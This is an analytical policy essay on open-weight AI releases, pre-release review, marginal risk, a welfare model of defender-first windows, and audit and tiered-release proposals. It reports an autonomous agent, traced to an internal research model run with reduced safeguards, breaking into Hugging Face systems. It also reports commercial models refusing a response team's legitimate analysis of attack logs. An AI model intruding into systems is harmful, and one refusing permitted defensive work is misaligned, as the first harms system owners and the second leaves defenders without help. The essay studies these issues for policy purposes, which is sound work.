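The value of early review depends on how likely it is to find the flaw and whether the developer acts on it. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the harm by about 29% in both cases. The absolute reduction is larger for weights only because there is more harm to prevent. The formula leaves out the cost of a longer review and any benefits users lose during a delay. For a dangerous capability, "repair" may mean cancelling the release.

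The other inputs can narrow the gap. If people abandon a model after six months, the harm over that period is 1.05 units with the software's adoption rate and 3.85 with the weights'. If nobody finds the flaw until the 24 months are over, the harm is 16.8 units at either rate. Software's high adoption rate therefore helps only once somebody finds the bug, and Heartbleed went unnoticed for slightly longer than 24 months.

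When the flaw is in the weights, s is most likely to be high if the flaw harms ordinary users and a few hosting companies handle most of the use, since those companies can install a corrected version for all their users. It may also be high for products that update automatically. Correcting a false claim requires no update to the weights, so s depends only on whether readers see and believe the correction. For a weak safeguard, s could be high among the customers of a public chatbot but close to zero among people who want harmful answers and have their own copy. For a dangerous capability, s will be close to zero among the people most likely to misuse it.

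## Whether the many-eyes argument holds for model weights

Public inspection of an open-weight model can help its users and the developers of later models. But it happens after the weights are published, so it cannot inform the decision to publish them or replace a review before release. Supporters of open weights have five main replies to this objection. None of them overcomes it, though some give good reasons to publish particular models.

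### The timing objection

Close inspection means studying a model's internal workings, training it further, or running it without a host's filters. The objection runs as follows:

1. The public can inspect a model closely only if it has the weights.
2. The public gets the weights only when the developer publishes them.
3. Nobody can undo publication.
4. A finding can inform a decision only while someone can still change that decision.
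5. Therefore, close public inspection of a model cannot inform the decision to publish its weights.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The premise that nobody can undo publication is the strongest, because both sides accept it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues want people to judge open models by their marginal risk, but they too describe release as irreversible in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

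The weakest premise is that close inspection requires the weights. Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service, where customers train a model with their own data and methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company believes this captures most of the benefits of openness, although it has a commercial interest in saying so. If a developer offered such a service before release, outsiders could learn what a modified model can do while the developer still had the option of keeping the weights private. They could not study the model's internal workings.

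The objection also applies only to close inspection. Before gpt-oss-20b was released, testers could have used prompts alone to find several of the failures that Lin and colleagues found in it. But a red team needs the weights to assess dangerous capabilities realistically, as the MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued in his November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

If every premise of the objection is true, developers need another source of evidence before they publish their weights, but it does not follow that they should keep the weights private.

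### Old versions of software

Supporters who compare weights with software can reply that nobody can recall software once it is released either. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* makes the comparison prominently, arguing that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", but it does not mention old versions.

Old versions of software also stay in use after a fix is released, as Heartbleed showed, but most owners of a faulty web server want the fix. The person keeping an old copy of a model that is good at hacking may be the attacker, and releasing a version that is less helpful for hacking would not protect anyone from that copy.

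The comparison works much better for defects that harm a model's own users. A company with the weights can correct a defect by fine-tuning its own copy, without waiting for the developer.

### Lessons for the next model

Thinking Machines wants each release to inform the next. This is the best of the replies because it accepts that public inspection comes too late for the released model but finds a benefit for other models. In the gpt-oss contest, for example, two contestants used the weights of gpt-oss-20b to explain a weakness that OpenAI's closed o4-mini shared. Casper, who mostly studies the risks, thinks it is hard to overstate how beneficial such research is.

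However, researchers can learn many of these lessons from fairly weak models such as gpt-oss-20b. They did not need anyone to publish a leading hacking model to discover how easily users can remove refusals. Some behaviour may appear only in very capable models, but vetted researchers could study those models before publication.

Developers also have to use what researchers learn. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They checked whether developers had followed four testing approaches that the researchers consider suited to open weights. Developers followed all four for only one family, and none for most families. This suggests that years of research on open models had changed few developers' tests, though it does not show that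 developers broke agreed rules, because the researchers chose the standards themselves.

### Marginal risk

If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, publishing another adds little risk, and it matters less if outsiders discover the new model's dangers late. This reply follows from Kapoor and colleagues' approach and is persuasive for the many open models that are well behind the best ones. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models far below the best closed ones, and the most intensive tests and outside audits for any that surpass them.

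But the reply depends on good pre-release review, because someone has to establish before release that a model adds little risk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models as "based on a moving target" and made without external oversight. The second criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI consulted outside reviewers, though none of them had a say in the decision. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

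The comparison also depends on which models count as similar. A closed model that refuses an attacker's requests is a poor substitute for an open one that complies. When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, it considered the related problem of whether the model would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if other models already had them.

Tse and colleagues warn that small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive models is 5% better at a dangerous task than the one before it. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the tenth model would be 63% better than the model that preceded the first.

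### Less inspection of closed models

The industry letter's signatories point out that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". An incident in July 2026 supports this claim. An autonomous agent broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The public could not have inspected that model, because OpenAI had never released it in any form. Commey cautions that publishing the weights would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

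This is a fair criticism of closed models, but it does not mean that open models are inspected any earlier. Either an open or a closed release could turn out safer if the problem is a defect in how the model treats its users, but if it is a dangerous capability, being able to withdraw the model matters more.

Governments could also improve inspection of closed models without asking anyone to publish them. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models. It also called for criteria for deciding which open models need testing before their weights become widely available.

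### Delay for defenders

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones their attackers use. If a developer withholds the weights, a well-funded attacker may find another way to get a similar model, while a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not.

This was a real problem after the Hugging Face break-in. The company's response team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also kept sensitive records inside the company.

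The account comes from Hugging Face, which did not name the companies whose models refused. GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case is a good argument for having some capable open models but a weaker one for publishing each new model. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep safeguards on hosted models and that defenders prepare a vetted model of their own as a fallback. Commey suggests providers could also create an emergency mode for identified responders, with logs and a later review.

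### Commey's welfare model

Commey turned this reply into a mathematical model that compares four policies for a laboratory with a dual-use AI model, meaning one that is useful for both attack and defence:

- Controlled access keeps the weights private.
- A defender-first window gives the model to selected defenders, then publishes the weights.
- Safeguarded release publishes the weights immediately with refusals and other default protections.
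- Minimally restricted release publishes them with few protections.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign model. They find one at the rates λ_S and λ_D, so they wait an average of 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. Commey's starting values of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Whenever λ_S exceeds λ_D, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with such a model than defenders get.

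Some people will find a substitute anyway, so release adds only what they would still lack. After t years, the expected addition for a group is:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q measures how useful the model is to the group. If q is 1 for everyone, after one year release gives sophisticated attackers about 0.39 units and defenders 0.50. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly a full unit. They may therefore gain the most.

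Commey then estimates the overall welfare W of each policy:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

The symbols mean:

- b: yearly benefits, such as privacy, competition and the ability to audit the model
- H: yearly harm, which rises with attackers' advantage over defenders and with opportunistic misuse
- I: a one-time cost for lasting losses, such as those that follow because nobody can recall the weights
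- ρ: the discount rate, which gives later years less weight

Commey calculated welfare with one set of starting values, then found the best policy for 2,048 other combinations. Welfare closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Welfare with the starting values | Combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded release | −1.112 | 43.6% |
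| Minimally restricted release | −1.955 | 6.8% |

With the starting values, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access to the model for 1.72 years and then publish it. Releasing it immediately with safeguards was almost as good. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

The percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of values, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded release in 33.4%. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter.

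None of these values was measured, and some of them favour openness. For example, Commey gives safeguarded release more than four times the yearly benefits of controlled access, and assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. The 62% seems high, because people can easily download copies without refusals. The starting values also leave out any one-time loss from a theft or failure at the company that keeps the weights, which favours control.

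The model is more useful for checking whether a delay would achieve anything. A head start works only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For a window of τ years, the probability of this is:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish their work. Commey sets it at 2.5, which means they take about five months on average. Commey does not apply the formula to actual windows, but with these rates it gives about 9% for the two weeks Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3, 18% for the 30 days in the American testing framework, and 58% for the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues favoured.

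Commey's work therefore supports part of the reply, since withholding an AI model can hurt defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But whether release is better depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Commey's model also cannot show whether public inspection makes release safer, because it treats auditing as part of a fixed yearly benefit and, like Landolt and colleagues' game, leaves out anything the laboratory might learn while it waits.

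### Who chooses the reviewers

If public inspection comes too late, the quality of the earlier review matters more. Developers usually choose who carries out that review, and there seems to be no study of how much this choice changes the results. Commey explains why a company may favor more restriction or more openness than is in the public interest. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from restriction, while one that wants its open model to become an industry standard profits from release, even though other people bear much of the harm from misuse.

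A company can influence a review without choosing dishonest or lenient reviewers. It can ask a narrow question, as OpenAI did when it invited METR to improve its tests of gpt-oss but not to judge the release. It can also choose experts in only one part of a problem. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but RAND presented the danger as much more urgent. A developer could get a reassuring or an alarming review from honest experts, depending on which group it consulted.

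Thinking Machines assigned its four outside testers to different fields, so none of them was responsible for dangers outside those fields. It summarised all their findings in one sentence. One tester, FAR.AI, later published its own report on Kimi K3.1 Pro. When testers are free to publish, readers can see their findings as well as the developer's interpretation.

Some risks still need to be assessed by selected experts. Few members of the public can tell a working weapon recipe from a plausible but useless one, and those who can should not discuss the details openly. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends pairing AI safety institutes with national security agencies, so that the institutes can use secret information in their tests and share guidance without revealing it.

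The risk of bias is greatest when one company chooses the reviewers, sets their questions and controls what they publish. It is lower if someone else appoints some of the reviewers, or if reviewers can investigate whatever worries them and publish without permission. A crowd is most useful for finding failures that no expert was asked to look for.

### Full-access audits and worst-case tests

Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to a model's weights and internal states before release. For the worst-case tests, auditors would modify the model as an attacker might, by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or merging it with another model.

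Such tests can be expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that the computing cost of fine-tuning and other modifications makes it hard to test many open models this way. The largest models also require a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends a system with at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests limiting the expense by comparing how much information each test provides with how much work it requires. Regulators should then prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective tests.

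In the cases so far, developers have chosen the auditors. An outside body could appoint them instead, but the developer would have to trust strangers with an unpublished model. A leak of the weights would be as permanent as a release, and the developer could no longer decide whether to release the model. It would be worse if the leaked copy were one that auditors had already modified for attacks.

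The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If each organisation with a copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with four organisations and about 40% with 50. Auditors can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's machines, where the developer can log their work and prevent downloads. But the developer would then see which weaknesses the auditors were looking for, and could restrict their tools.

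### Tiered release

In a tiered release, a developer opens a model to progressively larger groups, and each step depends on what people learned in the last one. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only credentialed researchers download models above a certain level of risk, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without handling the weights.

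This would bring in far more people than a few audits and could preserve some of the variety that made Raymond's argument persuasive. It requires continued spending on identity checks, monitoring and computers. It also disadvantages those left out, who may include small companies and researchers without a well-known institution behind them, both among the groups that open weights help most.

Developers would probably check the applicants, though safety institutes could set the rules. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that the institutes define risk thresholds and testing methods. Thinking Machines treats publication as possible but not guaranteed, but it has not yet decided what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next. Without such a rule, a developer could go through every stage and publish the weights regardless of the results.

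Verified downloads offer the weakest protection against leaks because they rely on each recipient's security. Sandboxes and hosted fine-tuning are safer because the weights stay with the developer. Casper mentions that a developer could also publish some layers of a model and keep the others on its own servers. Researchers do not yet know whether this can be secure, efficient and competitive with ordinary open models.

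### Profiles of likely attackers

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they are worried about before testing. Each description would cover the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This would force developers to explain why their tests suit the threat.

Zhang profiles a lone, radicalised microbiology researcher with several months, little money and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the science, so testers should ask people with similar training to use the model for planning and see whether it helps. Zhang also profiles five criminals with moderate funds who want quick profits but know little about their target. For them, testers should measure whether the model speeds up research on victims over several sessions.

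Developers have assumed very different attackers when testing their models. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, while the Apertus project focused on a moderately skilled person working at home. Reporting only that both models passed a worst-case test would hide this difference.

Testing against a well-funded attacker is expensive, although writing a profile is cheap. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning among operations that cost between $1 million and $10 million. An independent body would check that the developer had done the tests it promised, and would record the profiles and results in a public register. Zhang compares this with audits under ISO 9001, the international quality management standard. Companies usually choose and pay their own ISO 9001 auditors, so copying that system exactly would not solve the problem of selection.

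The proposal creates little risk of a leak, because the auditors would mainly check documents and procedures and would not need a copy of the weights. The register would leave out details that could help an attacker. But the auditors would not test the model themselves, a weakness the audit shares with METR's methodology review.

### Safe harbours, payments and mandatory review

Developers will do more of this work if they gain something from it. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta and colleagues propose giving laboratories this protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

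The public would give up some antitrust enforcement, and the laboratories would sell less access to their closed models. Supporters of open weights would get regular releases, and those who want stricter conditions would get outside tests. However, a company with a schedule to keep would prefer evaluators who approve its models on time, so it would be better for a public body to appoint them. Cooperation against theft could make leaks before release less likely, unless it required companies to share the models themselves. This safe harbour would protect developers but not outside testers such as Agarwal, who lost access to OpenAI's models while auditing Kimi K3.

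Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes instead that the US government promise to buy open models that meet criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He opposes a ban on open weights because other countries would then rely on Chinese models, whose safety the United States could do little to influence. Under his proposal, the government might set the criteria too low because it would want to show results for its money.

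Others would make review compulsory. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo from an American think tank, calls for an independent safety evaluation of each advanced model before its release in the United States. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding. Either proposal could stop developers from choosing their own reviewers, though an industry-funded body might still be reluctant to offend the companies it tests.

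A compulsory review can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories. But there are more open-weight developers than that, and a tester responsible for all of them would have had to examine the 37 model families in Paskov and colleagues' review within 16 months. It would need either a much larger staff or a rule that limited full reviews to the most capable models.
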